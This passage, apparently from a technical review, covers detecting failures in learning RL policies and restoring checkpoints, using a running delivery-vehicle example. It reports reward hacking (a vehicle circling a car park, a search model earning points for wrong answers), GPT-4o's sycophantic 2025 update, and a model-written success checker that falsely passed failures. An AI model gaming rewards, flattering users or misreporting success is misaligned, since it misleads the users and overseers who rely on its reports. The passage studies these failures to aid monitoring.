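4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and set the alarm threshold at the level that 5% of these smallest p-values fall below.

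If the recordings are representative, 5% of healthy 30-trip periods will now contain a false alarm, however many tests the operator runs. The method draws whole trips, which preserves the correlations within each trip but assumes that trips are independent of one another. Rain can lower the vehicle's returns for a whole afternoon. Random drawing scatters those trips among dry ones, so a real wet afternoon would set off more alarms than the simulation predicts. Drawing whole days instead of single trips would be a sensible fix.

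The experiments used trained policies for the pendulum, HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, with 100 runs per change in conditions. False-alarm rates were close to the intended 5%. The new tests detected every increase in the penalty for using the motors, usually within a few episodes, while the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test mostly missed them. On the pendulum, the plain mean did not detect even a tripling of that penalty. On HalfCheetah, the standard tests sometimes did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with ten full episodes, because the later steps added more noise than information. Using windows of both 5 and 50 episodes also helped, because the short window detected a 30% increase quickly but only the long one could detect a 10% increase.

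These results come from frozen policies and thousands of reference episodes. Greenberg and Mannor found that 300 episodes were enough for reasonable results on HalfCheetah, but a policy that changes after every episode never produces two episodes from the same distribution. Their test is therefore best suited to a restored checkpoint or a fallback controller, which does not change during use.

More recent work on frozen policies also finds simple reward monitoring weak. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) applied eight disturbances to each of 21 HalfCheetah policies. An alarm on reward, set at three standard deviations from normal, caught 44.0% of the 168 disturbances. An alarm on how well observations, actions and outcomes predicted one another caught 89.3%, with a median delay 4.4 times shorter. The comparison somewhat favoured the second alarm, which could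 fire on any of four measures while the reward alarm had only one, so their false-alarm rates may well have differed. The reward alarm also applied its limit to one window at a time, which the table above shows is a poor way to use reward. A CUSUM would have been a stronger baseline.

### Ctrl-Z: comparing a learner with its own past

Dasagi and colleagues wanted a test for a policy that is still learning. Their method, Ctrl-Z, creates a fixed policy to test by pausing the learner at regular intervals:

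1. Train for 30 episodes.
2. Freeze the weights, run 20 evaluation episodes, and save the weights together with the 20 returns.
3. Compare the new returns with those of every policy saved earlier.
4. If the new policy does badly enough against any of them, restore the one that beats it by the widest margin. Then continue training.

The comparison in step 3 counts wins. It pairs each of the M new returns with each of the M old ones and calculates the share of pairs in which the new return is higher:

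ρ = (1/M²) × (number of pairs with R_new > R_old)

For example, if the new policy returns 88, 95 and 79 and the old one 101, 92 and 97, the new policy wins only one of nine pairs, 95 against 92, and ρ is 0.11. With 20 episodes each, there are 400 pairs. Ctrl-Z rolls back if the smallest ρ is below 0.1. (An integral in the paper for the same probability has the two policies the wrong way round, so a programmer should work from the count.)

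This is the statistic used in the Mann–Whitney test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Dasagi and colleagues chose it because the returns of their simulated robots often had irregular distributions that changed during training. Because the statistic uses only the order of the returns, a single extreme episode has little influence on it.

They chose the threshold using a learner known for its noisy updates, on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the highest rewards over 50 runs each. They then tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, for a million steps per run. With the learning algorithm DDPG at twice its recommended learning rate, Ctrl-Z recovered quickly from collapses that otherwise lasted a long time. In another experiment, they changed every setting at random to between 50% and 150% of its usual value. A version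 of Ctrl-Z earned more reward over the whole of training than plain DDPG on five of the six tasks. TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG, did about equally well with and without Ctrl-Z, as one would expect of an algorithm that rarely collapses.

#### What a threshold of 0.1 can detect

For the vehicle, this threshold would miss falls that matter. If two policies have normally distributed returns with the same standard deviation σ, and the new one is worse by d on average, its expected win share is

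ρ = Φ(−d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Equal policies give 0.5 and a 10-point fall gives 0.24. The share reaches 0.1 only at a fall of 1.8 standard deviations, or 18 points. With 20 episodes each, chance moves the measured share by around 0.08, so a policy that has lost 10 points fails a single comparison only a few times in a hundred. An 18-point fall has about an even chance of detection. A 30-point fall gives a share of 0.02 and almost always leads to a rollback.

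A win-share cut-off of 0.1 is far stricter than a 10% significance level. When two policies are equal, the measured share has a standard deviation of 0.092, so 0.1 lies more than four standard deviations below the expected 0.5. A conventional test at the 5% level would put the cut-off near 0.35 and detect a 10-point fall about nine times in ten.

Loosening the threshold that far would cause more needless rollbacks as the history of saved policies grows. Suppose the learner has saved 20 policies, all as good as the new one. At a cut-off of 0.35, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but some saved policy will have had a lucky set of 20 trips, so about a third of evaluations would end in a needless rollback. The strict threshold makes such errors very rare, but Ctrl-Z can still restore the luckiest checkpoint instead of the best one. Keeping only the few highest scorers, which Dasagi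 and colleagues suggest if storage is short, doesn't prevent this.

#### What the evaluations cost

The comparisons take almost no computing time, because the software reuses the stored returns and drives only the current policy. The main drawback is the number of evaluation episodes, 20 out of every 50. Ctrl-Z adds them to the replay buffer and trains twice as often afterwards to make up for the pause. The vehicle could even make paid deliveries during these episodes, but the learner can't improve and the test has no result until they are over.

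If a faulty update arrives just after an evaluation, the vehicle drives 30 training trips and 20 evaluation trips before Ctrl-Z reacts. A fall of 30 points per trip would lose 1,500 points over those 50 trips, while CUSUM would catch it in about three. Dasagi and colleagues acknowledge that the extra episodes may be costly on real robots, and propose a rolling evaluation during normal operation as a future improvement. An operator could run CUSUM on every trip to catch collapses, and use the 20 frozen evaluation trips only when the cause is unclear.

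### When the task changes

Ctrl-Z compares current returns with past returns, so it can't distinguish a worse policy from a harder task. On the icy paths described earlier, where the current policy's average return falls from 100 to 75, its expected win share against returns recorded in dry weather is 0.04. Ctrl-Z would therefore restore a dry-weather policy, which does even worse on ice.

Some systems therefore try to detect that the conditions have changed. *Bayesian online change detection* does this by keeping a probability for every possible *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. In the notation of Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *BAPR*, ρ(h) is the probability of run length h, ξ is the latest observation, and H is the assumed chance of a change at each step. The update has two parts:

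new ρ(h) ∝ ρ(h − 1) × p(ξ | h − 1) × (1 − H), for h > 0

new ρ(0) ∝ H × Σ ρ(h′) × p(ξ | h′)

In the first line, nothing has changed and every run grows by one. In the second, a change has just occurred and the run length returns to zero. The factor p(ξ | h), the probability of the observation given the data since the last change, moves belief towards the run lengths that predicted the observation well.

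As a rough example, suppose the operator expects a change once in 200 trips. An unchanged vehicle should return 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The operator knows little about returns after a change, so the predicted standard deviation is then 30. A trip that returns 70 is 18 times as probable after a change. The first such trip raises the probability of a recent change from 0.5% to about 8%, a second to more than 60%, and a third to about 97%. Unlike CUSUM, the method gives a probability that the operator can weigh against the risks of acting and waiting.

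BAPR feeds the method a "surprise" signal that combines shifts in reward with disagreement among several critics. Its assumed variance grows with run length, so a surprise makes longer run lengths more probable, the reverse of the usual effect. BAPR therefore raises an alarm when the average run length rises above its recent level. The learner then chooses actions more cautiously instead of restoring an old policy.

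Zhang and Zheng prove that detection is fast if the different conditions produce clearly separate signals, and much of their theory has a machine-checked proof. In practice the signals were less distinct. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the gravity, body mass or joint damping changed 22 times, and the method detected 13 of the changes, with a median delay of 13 training iterations. On HalfCheetah, removing the detector lowered the average return by 21%. Replacing it with a simple rule that made the controller cautious whenever reward dropped was worse, lowering the return by 31%. These percentages are only suggestive because each variant had three runs and the results differed widely between runs.

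Detection is much easier when the designer knows which changes are possible. A revised version of *BAPR* drops the run-length method and assumes that motor commands may be reversed in only four known patterns. It learns from labelled examples to recognise each pattern from the robot's movements. On HalfCheetah it identified the right pattern 98.55% of the time, with a median delay of three steps. Zhang and Zheng say that handling arbitrary changes would need a different mechanism. A delivery company could train a similar detector for a few known conditions, such as ice or a heavy load, though a thermometer and a scale would measure both more directly.

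Another option is to let the monitor keep learning too. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) does this for robots that carry out tasks from camera images and written instructions. Its monitor predicts whether the current attempt will fail and updates its predictions as outcomes arrive. In the first 20 episodes after a change in conditions, it raised an alarm in 79% to 95% of failing episodes, depending on the set of tasks. A monitor that had stopped learning did so in 44% to 92%. Both gave false alarms in roughly 10% of successful episodes, as intended, so a looser threshold doesn't explain the difference. This kind of monitor needs feedback on whether each attempt succeeded. It also warns only about single attempts, so an operator would still have to decide when a run of warnings justifies replacing the policy.

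### Running the old policy alongside the new one

An operator needs to compare both policies under the same conditions to know which to use, even with a perfect change detector. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much such a comparison can reveal. Its experiments changed the reward function while a team of simulated agents was learning, and included matching runs without the change. The two sets of learning curves separated soon after the change. But the online detector, which had no matching run for comparison, fired in only one of three runs, and long after the change. Making it more sensitive brought earlier detections but many more alarms before the change.

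A vehicle on the street can't run the old and new policies under identical conditions, but the operator can alternate between them. After an alarm, the software freezes both policies and randomly assigns one to each trip. The assignment is random because if the old policy ran in the mornings and the new one in the afternoons, the effects of traffic could be mistaken for differences between the policies.

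Suppose the new policy's average reward has dropped from 100 to 88. If the old policy still averages 100, the new one caused the drop and a rollback will help. If the old policy also averages 88, the task has become harder and a rollback will gain nothing. If the old policy does worse than the new one, as the dry-weather policy did on ice, the operator should keep the new one.

The price depends mainly on the size of the gap. For a 5% chance of wrongly blaming the new policy and an 80% chance of catching a real difference d, each policy needs about

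n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (σ/d)²

trips. For a 10-point gap, that is 13 trips each, or 26 in all. For a 5-point gap it is 50 each, and for a 30-point gap two or three each would do. Pairing trips on the same route at nearly the same time can reduce these numbers. If the two returns in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is half as large, and so is the number of trips.

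If the new policy is 10 points worse per trip, its 13 test trips lose 130 points compared with an immediate rollback. If the old policy is worse, its test trips lose points instead, but an immediate rollback would have lost points at the same rate until someone noticed. When the fall is large enough to suggest danger, the operator can send the vehicle out under a safe controller and compare the two policies in a simulator or on a closed course.

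The operator could also reserve one trip in ten for the old policy at all times, so that comparison data are already available when an alarm sounds. Detecting a 10-point gap this way takes about 70 trips instead of 26, because the old policy's average is based on so few of them. If the learner has improved by 10 points since the checkpoint, the operator loses an average of 1 point per trip for as long as the arrangement lasts. This loss is hard to justify unless the weather or the routes change often.

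## Warning signs other than reward, and rewards that mislead

Any test on returns needs some bad trips before it can raise an alarm. CUSUM takes about ten trips to detect a 10-point decline, so the delivery vehicle would drive with a faulty policy for most of an hour. The learning software also computes other numbers at every update, and some of them change before the return does. Recording them adds almost no overhead, but none of them directly measures how well the vehicle drives.

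### Signals from inside the learner

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. If p(a) is the probability of action a, then

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Suppose the vehicle's policy picks one of five accelerations. If all five are equally likely, the entropy is 1.61. If one has a probability of 90% and the other four share the rest equally, the entropy falls to 0.46, and at 99% it falls to 0.07.

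Reinforcement learning tends to lower a policy's entropy, because raising the probability of actions that worked leaves less for the others. Some decline is a normal part of learning, but if entropy falls too far, the policy hardly ever tries an alternative. A vehicle in this state could still average 100 on dry paths, but at the first frost its braking would vary too little for it to learn that braking earlier is better.

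The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far a policy has moved from an earlier one, such as the last checkpoint:

KL = Σ p_new(a) log [ p_new(a) / p_old(a) ]

If the policy instead draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an update shifts the mean by d, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.2 metres per second squared, a shift of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.125 and a shift of 0.2 gives 0.5. A high divergence shows that behaviour has changed a lot, but a large improvement would also raise it.

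A spike in the *gradient norm*, the length of the gradient, can come just before the values in a network diverge. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, the updates grow along with the weight, so a monitor that tracks their size would detect the divergence even though the return never changes.

The *spread of rewards* matters most for learners that make several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that beat the group's average. If every attempt earns the same reward, none beats the average, so the gradient is zero and learning stops, even though the mean reward may look fine. The spread would be less useful for the vehicle, which never repeats a trip exactly and whose returns vary with the weather.

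*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives example values for these four signals from training language models on one or a few graphics processors. A language model's actions are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

| Signal | Warning value in Verma's language-model training | Failure that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | A slide from about 0.4 towards 0.05; act after about 10 steps below 0.10 | The model gives nearly identical answers and stops exploring |
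| Spread of rewards | Zero, while the mean is not | Learning stalls for lack of a gradient |
| KL divergence from the original model | More than about 0.5 | The model drifts from its original abilities, often by exploiting the reward |
| Gradient norm | Sudden spikes; a usual limit is 1.0 | The updates blow up |

According to Verma, most failing runs show warning signs other than reward 30 to 100 steps before the problem is visible in the reward itself. In one pattern, training looks stable for about 80 steps and then suddenly collapses because entropy has been falling while the learning rate stayed at its peak.

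Verma calls the thresholds starting points, and they don't fit all of Verma's own runs. One search agent's entropy was 0.188 at the start of training, less than half the level in the table, and fell to 0.070 over 250 steps. For a controller with continuous actions, the absolute levels are meaningless because entropy depends on the units of acceleration and can be negative. Halving the random variation lowers entropy by 0.69 whatever the units, so the vehicle's operator could watch for a change from the level in a healthy period. The operator would also need to know how often healthy learners cross the same threshold, which can't be learned from a catalogue of failures.

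### Why a falling loss proves little

A learner's *loss* measures the error in its predictions. Engineers often track it on *validation data*, which the learner has not trained on. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) describes a case in which using a rise in validation loss as a trigger would have been useless.

The task was LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land softly on a pad. The researchers recorded 872 episodes flown by human pilots and used them to train a *world model*, a network that predicts the next observation and reward for a given action. A planner then flew the craft. At every step, it tried sequences of 25 actions inside the world model and carried out the first action of the best sequence. The researchers saved 100 checkpoints per run and scored each by letting the planner fly 20 episodes with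 it.

Five of eight models trained with identical code and different random seeds collapsed, meaning that the planner's return rose, peaked and then fell. Validation loss kept improving through the collapse. In a comparison of five runs, the one with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best return. Even with the same seed and settings, a run on one model of graphics card ended with an average return of 158, and a run on another ended at −32.

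Smolyanskiy and Shock then searched for other predictors of collapse in the model and the recorded data. They took 27 measures, summarised each in four ways, and compared the 108 results with what happened in 17 runs. The best had a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome, but with so many candidates, a correlation that high could arise by chance. In 12 new runs it was close to zero. They also fixed the threshold of one detector and applied it to 13 later runs, where it caught two collapses, missed seven and raised one false alarm. In earlier versions of their paper, they had claimed on the basis of a single run that this detector's measure predicted performance, but they have since withdrawn that claim.

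This is probably because the recordings cover states that human pilots reached, while a collapse develops over hundreds of steps in states that the planner's own actions lead to. The world models also predicted rare but decisive events poorly. For a crash 25 steps ahead, they predicted a reward of −7 to −10 when the true value was −100. They made the same error in healthy runs, so it can't explain why only some runs collapsed. On a second task, reaching for a target with a simulated arm, none of the eight runs collapsed, so the problem may depend heavily on the task.

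The vehicle has no world model, but its critic's loss could mislead in the same way. If the policy learned to stay parked, every reward would be zero. The critic would soon learn to predict this, and its loss would fall to almost nothing. The loss would also rise on the first day of a new route, even if nothing was wrong. Test trips are therefore worth running when the loss rises, and should not be skipped just because it falls. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend a small budget of tests in which the controller acts.

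### Unfamiliar conditions and disagreeing networks

A fallback trigger can also test whether the controller is working under conditions like those it was trained in. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared three such triggers for video streaming. A learned controller called Pensieve chose the picture quality of each four-second piece of video. Its score rose with quality and fell with every pause and every change in quality. When a trigger fired, a simple, widely tested rule took over.

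- *Novelty detection* compares recent network speeds with those in the training data. The simple rule takes over after three consecutive samples that look unfamiliar.
- *Value disagreement* uses five critics trained on the same experience from different random starting weights. They should agree where the data were plentiful and differ where the data were thin.
- *Action disagreement* does the same with five separately trained policies, and uses KL divergence to measure how far their choices are from the average.

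For both kinds of disagreement, the researchers discarded the two outputs furthest from the average. They then measured how much the disagreement among the other three fluctuated over the last five decisions, and the trigger fired when this fluctuation was too large several times in a row.

The experiments used six sets of network speeds, two recorded on real mobile networks and four synthetic. Training on one set and testing on another gave 30 mismatched pairs. For a fair comparison, the thresholds were set so that all three triggers performed equally well when training and test conditions matched. In those conditions, Pensieve with a trigger scored lower than Pensieve alone but higher than the simple rule.

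Scores for the mismatched pairs are scaled so that random choices score 0 and the simple rule scores 1. Pensieve alone usually scored below 1 and sometimes below 0. Each trigger improved its mean, median and worst scores. Novelty detection had the highest mean and the least bad worst score, while value disagreement reached the highest single score. With action disagreement, the mean was still below 0, worse than choosing at random.

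Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five policies had learned different but equally good ways to act, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions. The threshold for disagreement then had to be loose, and it missed many unfamiliar conditions. The five critics avoided this problem because they all judged the same policy. Novelty detection was also by far the fastest to train, taking under eight seconds, compared with about four hours for a critic and eight hours for a policy.

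Later work has found limits to both of the better triggers, critic disagreement and novelty detection. Zhang and Zheng's BAPR, which relies partly on critic disagreement, missed many of the changes to its simulated robot. Novelty detection looks for changed conditions, so it may miss a faulty policy in familiar ones. Smolyanskiy and Shock measured the distance between their planner's imagined states and the training data in nine runs. The distance stayed flat in all nine, including those that collapsed, although the test could not cover the landing itself.

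Novelty can also be harmless. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) compared monitors on 1,000 changed cases in the video game Seaquest. The program playing the game failed in 295 cases and still worked in 705. A general monitor's structural statistics raised an alarm in 94% of the failing cases, but also in 71% of the working ones. Its count of successes, used alone, raised an alarm in 65% of the failing cases and 10% of the working ones. Triggering rollbacks from the structural statistics would therefore discard many policies that still worked. Counting successes is far more selective, but it needs a reliable signal of success while the system is running.

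### When measured reward rises and real performance falls

Suppose the delivery vehicle learns to circle a large, empty car park. In five minutes it earns points for ground covered and loses none for hard braking, so its return is 115 even though it delivers nothing. This is *reward hacking*, in which a learner raises its measured reward in a way its designers did not intend.

A trigger based on return can't detect a policy that earns reward by circling the car park. Each such trip subtracts 20 points from the CUSUM score S, which can't go below zero, so S stays at zero. If the software saves the policy with the highest return, the circling policy becomes the checkpoint. With the reference updated to 115, a policy that delivered parcels and averaged 100 would look like a 15-point decline, and the trigger would replace it with the circling policy.

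Verma saw something similar in a language model that answered questions with a search tool. The reward combined a score for the right answer with points for good habits, such as basing the answer on the retrieved text, and the model could earn those points even when its answer was wrong. By step 1,000 the reward had risen to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on separate questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Some of Verma's early tests used only about 36 questions per data set, so the size of the drop may be imprecise. Verma then changed the formula so that wrong answers earned no points for good habits, and reports that the reward hacking stopped.

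More data does not help if it all comes from the same faulty source. Ma and Wu showed this in an experiment separate from their work on admitting updates. In the experiment, an action a moves an object by a − 0.35a². A *proxy*, a model that stands in for the real system, assumes that the movement is proportional to a, which is nearly true for the actions between 0.05 and 0.3 used to fit it. A search then uses the proxy to find an action that moves the object by about 0.65. Ignoring noise in the data, the search selects an action of about 0.71, which actually moves the object by only 0.53, a miss well outside the tolerance of 0.06.

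Ma and Wu ran a search over 256 actions, scoring each on the same 16 targets. The proxy overstated the winning action's success rate by 40.8 percentage points, and by 41.9 points when the experiment was repeated with 16 fresh targets for every action. The gap was less than half a point when the true relationship was a straight line, so that the proxy had the right form. Selection bias also remained with fresh targets. The winner's score during the search exceeded its score on new proxy targets by 11.5 points when the targets were reused and by 19.3 when they were fresh, because the search still favoured actions with lucky scores.

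The experiment is a one-step toy problem, and its designers made the proxy wrong on purpose. But a fitness gate that tests fast driving would have the same problem if its simulator were fitted to slow driving, no matter how many simulated trips it used.

### A success checker that passed failures

A robot's check for whether an attempt succeeded can also be wrong. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote control programs for robot arms and improved them from experience. In one setting, the model had no outside judge and had to write its own success checker. In one run, it calibrated the checker on 16 episodes, three of which were failures. Nothing had moved in any of those three, so they could not show whether the checker would recognise a failure in which something did move.

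The checker passed 699 later attempts, and 637 of those passes (91%) were wrong. A pass ended the attempt, so those 637 attempts stopped without another try at grasping the object. The model saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session. The run finished with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup but without that checker. Luck may account for part of the difference, since two other runs with identical setups differed by 20.9 points.

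Three failures would have been too few even if they had been typical, because a checker that catches three out of three could still miss up to 63% of failures, at 95% confidence. A person who checked two of the 699 passes at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one error.

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of checkers used in robot simulations, names the two errors a checker can make. A *phantom success* is credit for an attempt that did not do what the instruction asked, and a *silent failure* is credit withheld from one that did. Phantom successes are more dangerous for a trigger because they prevent an alarm, while silent failures cause false alarms, which an operator will probably investigate.

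*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes experiments that added errors to the success detector of a robot following a series of commands. An error rate of 10% did no damage. At higher rates, false failures had only a moderate effect, but false passes hurt performance drastically, probably because the robot went on to the next command before finishing the last one. The errors occurred at random from moment to moment, so a false failure was soon corrected, but a real detector may repeat the same mistake for much longer.

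Checks on individual steps can also miss failures. In *ReSkill* (2026), a robot learning to put away tools succeeded in 176 of 202 late episodes, but 24 of the 26 failures had passed the system's step checks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A rise in measured approval led OpenAI to release a worse model to the public. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that was trained with several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

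OpenAI had tested the candidate before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers instead.

The release was complete on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked, but it started only after all users had received the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

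The user trial was a weak check for this fault because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

### What a check must be independent of

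Testing a policy on new data corrects only for the luck that helped select it. The check must also avoid sharing flaws with the reward formula and the sensors or models behind it. Luo and colleagues warn that an automated check on a robot's grasp can miss what it does not sense, and that learning can then reinforce the error. Suppose a vehicle measures distance by counting wheel turns. On ice, its wheels spin and the count goes up while the vehicle stands still. A second monitor that reads the same wheel sensor will make the same mistake. If two checks each miss 10% of faults, only 1% of faults will get past both when their errors are unrelated, but the full 10% will when a shared sensor causes all the misses.

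A better check for the vehicle would be the recipient's confirmation that the parcel arrived. It relies on neither the wheel sensor nor the reward formula, and it would expose both the spinning wheels and the circling in the car park within a trip or two. The learner must not be able to write to the record of confirmations. The operator should also keep confirmations out of the reward, because a learner trained on them may find ways to get them without good deliveries, such as handing parcels to whoever is nearest. The operator would then need another check.

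Confirmations don't record speeding or frightened pedestrians, so someone should also watch a random sample of trips. If an observer follows one trip in 20, a fault that affects every trip will last 20 trips on average before anyone sees it, and about one time in 20 it will last for 60 or more. These audits are too slow to replace CUSUM or the braking routine, but they can find faults that the automatic monitors can't measure.

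## Restoring an earlier checkpoint

If an alarm sounds and a comparison of the old and new policies shows that the new one is at fault, copying the old weights back takes a fraction of a second. But other parts of the learner changed along with the weights, and some of them can make the restored policy perform worse or develop the same fault again.

### What a full checkpoint contains

In *AutoRL*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a team of AI agents that supervises the training of language models. When these agents restart a run from a checkpoint, they restore the model, the optimiser, the step counter, the state of the data-collection software and, where available, the random-number state and the position in the training data. A controller like the delivery vehicle's also has a critic, a replay buffer and running statistics on its inputs.

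| Part of the learner | What goes wrong if the newer version stays | When to keep the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | The fault remains | Never, if the policy caused the decline |
| Critic | Its estimates describe the faulty policy, and its errors may have caused the fault | When conditions have changed and its estimates are still sound |
| Target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic | It pulls the restored critic towards the newer estimates | Only together with the newer critic |
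| Optimiser's running averages | The next updates have the wrong direction or size | When the learner will go on training on data like the most recent |
| Replay buffer | The learner trains on the faulty policy's trips | When the records are accurate and the learner can tell good actions from bad |
| Input normalisation | The policy misreads its sensors | Only together with the newer policy |
| Random-number state | Usually nothing | Almost always, unless an engineer wants to reproduce the failure |
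| Exploration and learning-rate schedules | An early policy trains with settings meant for a later stage | When the earlier settings helped cause the failure |

Restoring a policy without its old input normalisation statistics can make it misbehave on the first trip. Many learners subtract a running mean from each reading and divide by a running standard deviation. Suppose the vehicle's speed had a mean of 2 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.5 at the checkpoint, and a faulty policy then drove slowly for many trips, lowering these to 1 and 0.25. At 2 metres per second, the restored policy should receive an input of 0. With the newer statistics it receives (2 − 1)/0.25 = 4, which corresponded to 4 metres per second at the checkpoint, so it brakes hard unnecessarily.

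A leftover target network causes harm more slowly. Many learners use this copy of the critic to estimate the value of the next situation, because a critic that learns from its own latest estimates is less stable. In the braking example from the first section, the critic's estimate rose from 15 to 15.104 because the next situation was worth 16. If the target network still holds an inflated value of 40 for that situation, the same update moves the restored critic to 15 + 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.99 × 40 − 15) = 17.48.

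The *optimiser* is the routine that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Adam, a common one, keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of each step. Suppose a long collapse made the gradients ten times larger, so that the average square is 100 times its normal size. If the operator restores the weights but not these averages, steps shrink to about a tenth of their normal size. With the usual decay rate of 0.999 per update, they have recovered to only a sixth after 1,000 updates.

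The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. If the operator restores the old averages and the new data produce gradients ten times larger, the average gradient catches up within about 20 updates but the average squared gradient takes longer, so steps are about five times too large. *COPUS* (2026), a study of language-model training, attributes some of its *loss spikes* (sudden jumps in training error) to a similar lag. Clearing the averages may do little harm. When Smolyanskiy and Shock did so partway through training two of their world models, one became moderately worse and the other stayed healthy.

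### Why a restored learner fails again

If the operator restores every part of the learner and changes nothing, the learner returns to the state that led to the fault, with the same data and settings. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes the training of a family of language models, gives two examples of faults that persisted after a restore. The training monitor responded to loss spikes by resuming from a recent checkpoint. Around step 199,555, the loss rose twentyfold, to about 18, and the monitor went back to step 199,500. The problem ended only after a rollback to step 196,000. A little later, the monitor resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, and training recovered only after a rollback to step 200,000. The developers had set no limit on retries because repeated failures at one step alert an engineer that the checkpoint is suspect.

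Earlier teams had tried changing the data or the learning rate. As *COPUS* recounts, Google's largest PaLM model had roughly 20 loss spikes during training. Each time, the team went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike. The team behind OPT, Meta's language model, lowered the learning rate before restarting. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) later tested skipping data. The experiment skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and went back to an earlier optimiser state, but more spikes followed. The proposed explanation is that the weights and optimiser state had already become unstable, and the skipped batches merely exposed this. That would also explain why a checkpoint from 20 steps before a spike did not help the K2-Horizon team.

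Many spikes need no rollback. *BioMatrix* (2026), a model trained on biological sequences and text, recovered from every spike unaided, and checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike did about equally well on validation data. *K2-V2* (2025) ignored narrow spikes and rolled back after wide ones, which sometimes hurt later performance. The vehicle's operator can likewise ignore a single bad trip and wait for CUSUM to raise an alarm.

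A vehicle on the street never repeats a trip exactly, so a restored learner may avoid the same fault by luck. Smolyanskiy and Shock had identical runs collapse on one graphics card but not on another, which shows how much small differences can matter. The operator shouldn't count on this if the learning rate or the reward formula caused the fault.

What to change depends on the cause of the failure. The agents in Tang and colleagues' system kept a coding model training for 14.7 days despite 11 failures. Three involved worker processes or communication, for which a restart can be enough. Seven produced invalid numbers. After repeated failures of this kind, the agents put tighter limits on each policy change, cut the learning rate from 5 millionths to 2 millionths and used more precise arithmetic in part of the network. One of their repairs caused a new crash, so they withdrew it and kept the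 rest. The model's success rate rose from 52.3% to a peak of 65.1% and ended at 63.2%. There was no matching run without the changes, so nobody knows how many failures they prevented.

### Long-MDR: a rollback with new settings

*Long-MDR* trains a language model to answer questions by searching the web and inspecting images. It addresses a collapse in entropy, after which the model keeps repeating a narrow set of searches. The procedure has five steps:

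1. Track moving averages of the policy's entropy, H, and of its score for correct answers, a. The score leaves out the bonuses and penalties that also enter the reward, so they can't disguise a plateau.
2. At update u, compare both averages with their values w updates earlier. The trigger fires if the following holds for several checks in a row:

   H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H and |a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

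3. Restore the policy and the optimiser from the last checkpoint before the collapse.
4. Raise the weight of the entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour, to 0.005, and lower the learning rate from 2 to 1.5 millionths.
5. Resume training until the score reaches a new plateau.

The trigger also requires a plateau because some fall in entropy is normal. It can still fire by mistake, since a learner that has found the best available policy may also vary its actions less while its score stays flat. The extra bonus starts only after a collapse because early training already includes plenty of exploration, and more could interfere with newly learned behaviour.

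In the reported run, training resumed from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, the model drifted from its starting point more slowly, and its validation score rose above the original run's. At step 25 it answered 42.3% of a set of difficult browsing questions. Collecting the experience for each step took about 25 minutes, so ending an unproductive run early saved a lot of time.

This is one run, and the original continuation kept the old settings, so the comparison can't separate the effect of going back to step 20 from that of the stronger bonus and lower learning rate. Separating them would require applying the new settings to the collapsed policy.

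### Continuing to train instead

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar comparison. In its experiments, language models first trained on rewards computed from their own outputs, such as how confident they were, which made their answers much less varied. Training then switched to a different reward signal for 40 steps, starting from either step 50 or the collapsed model at step 105. With three versions of the original reward, the runs from step 50 peaked at accuracies of 14.6%, 15.1% and 14.3%, and the runs from step 105 at 14.2%, 14.8% and 13.9%. Restoring the earlier checkpoint therefore raised peak accuracy by less than half a percentage point. However, the most severely collapsed model fell back to 12.9% by the end.

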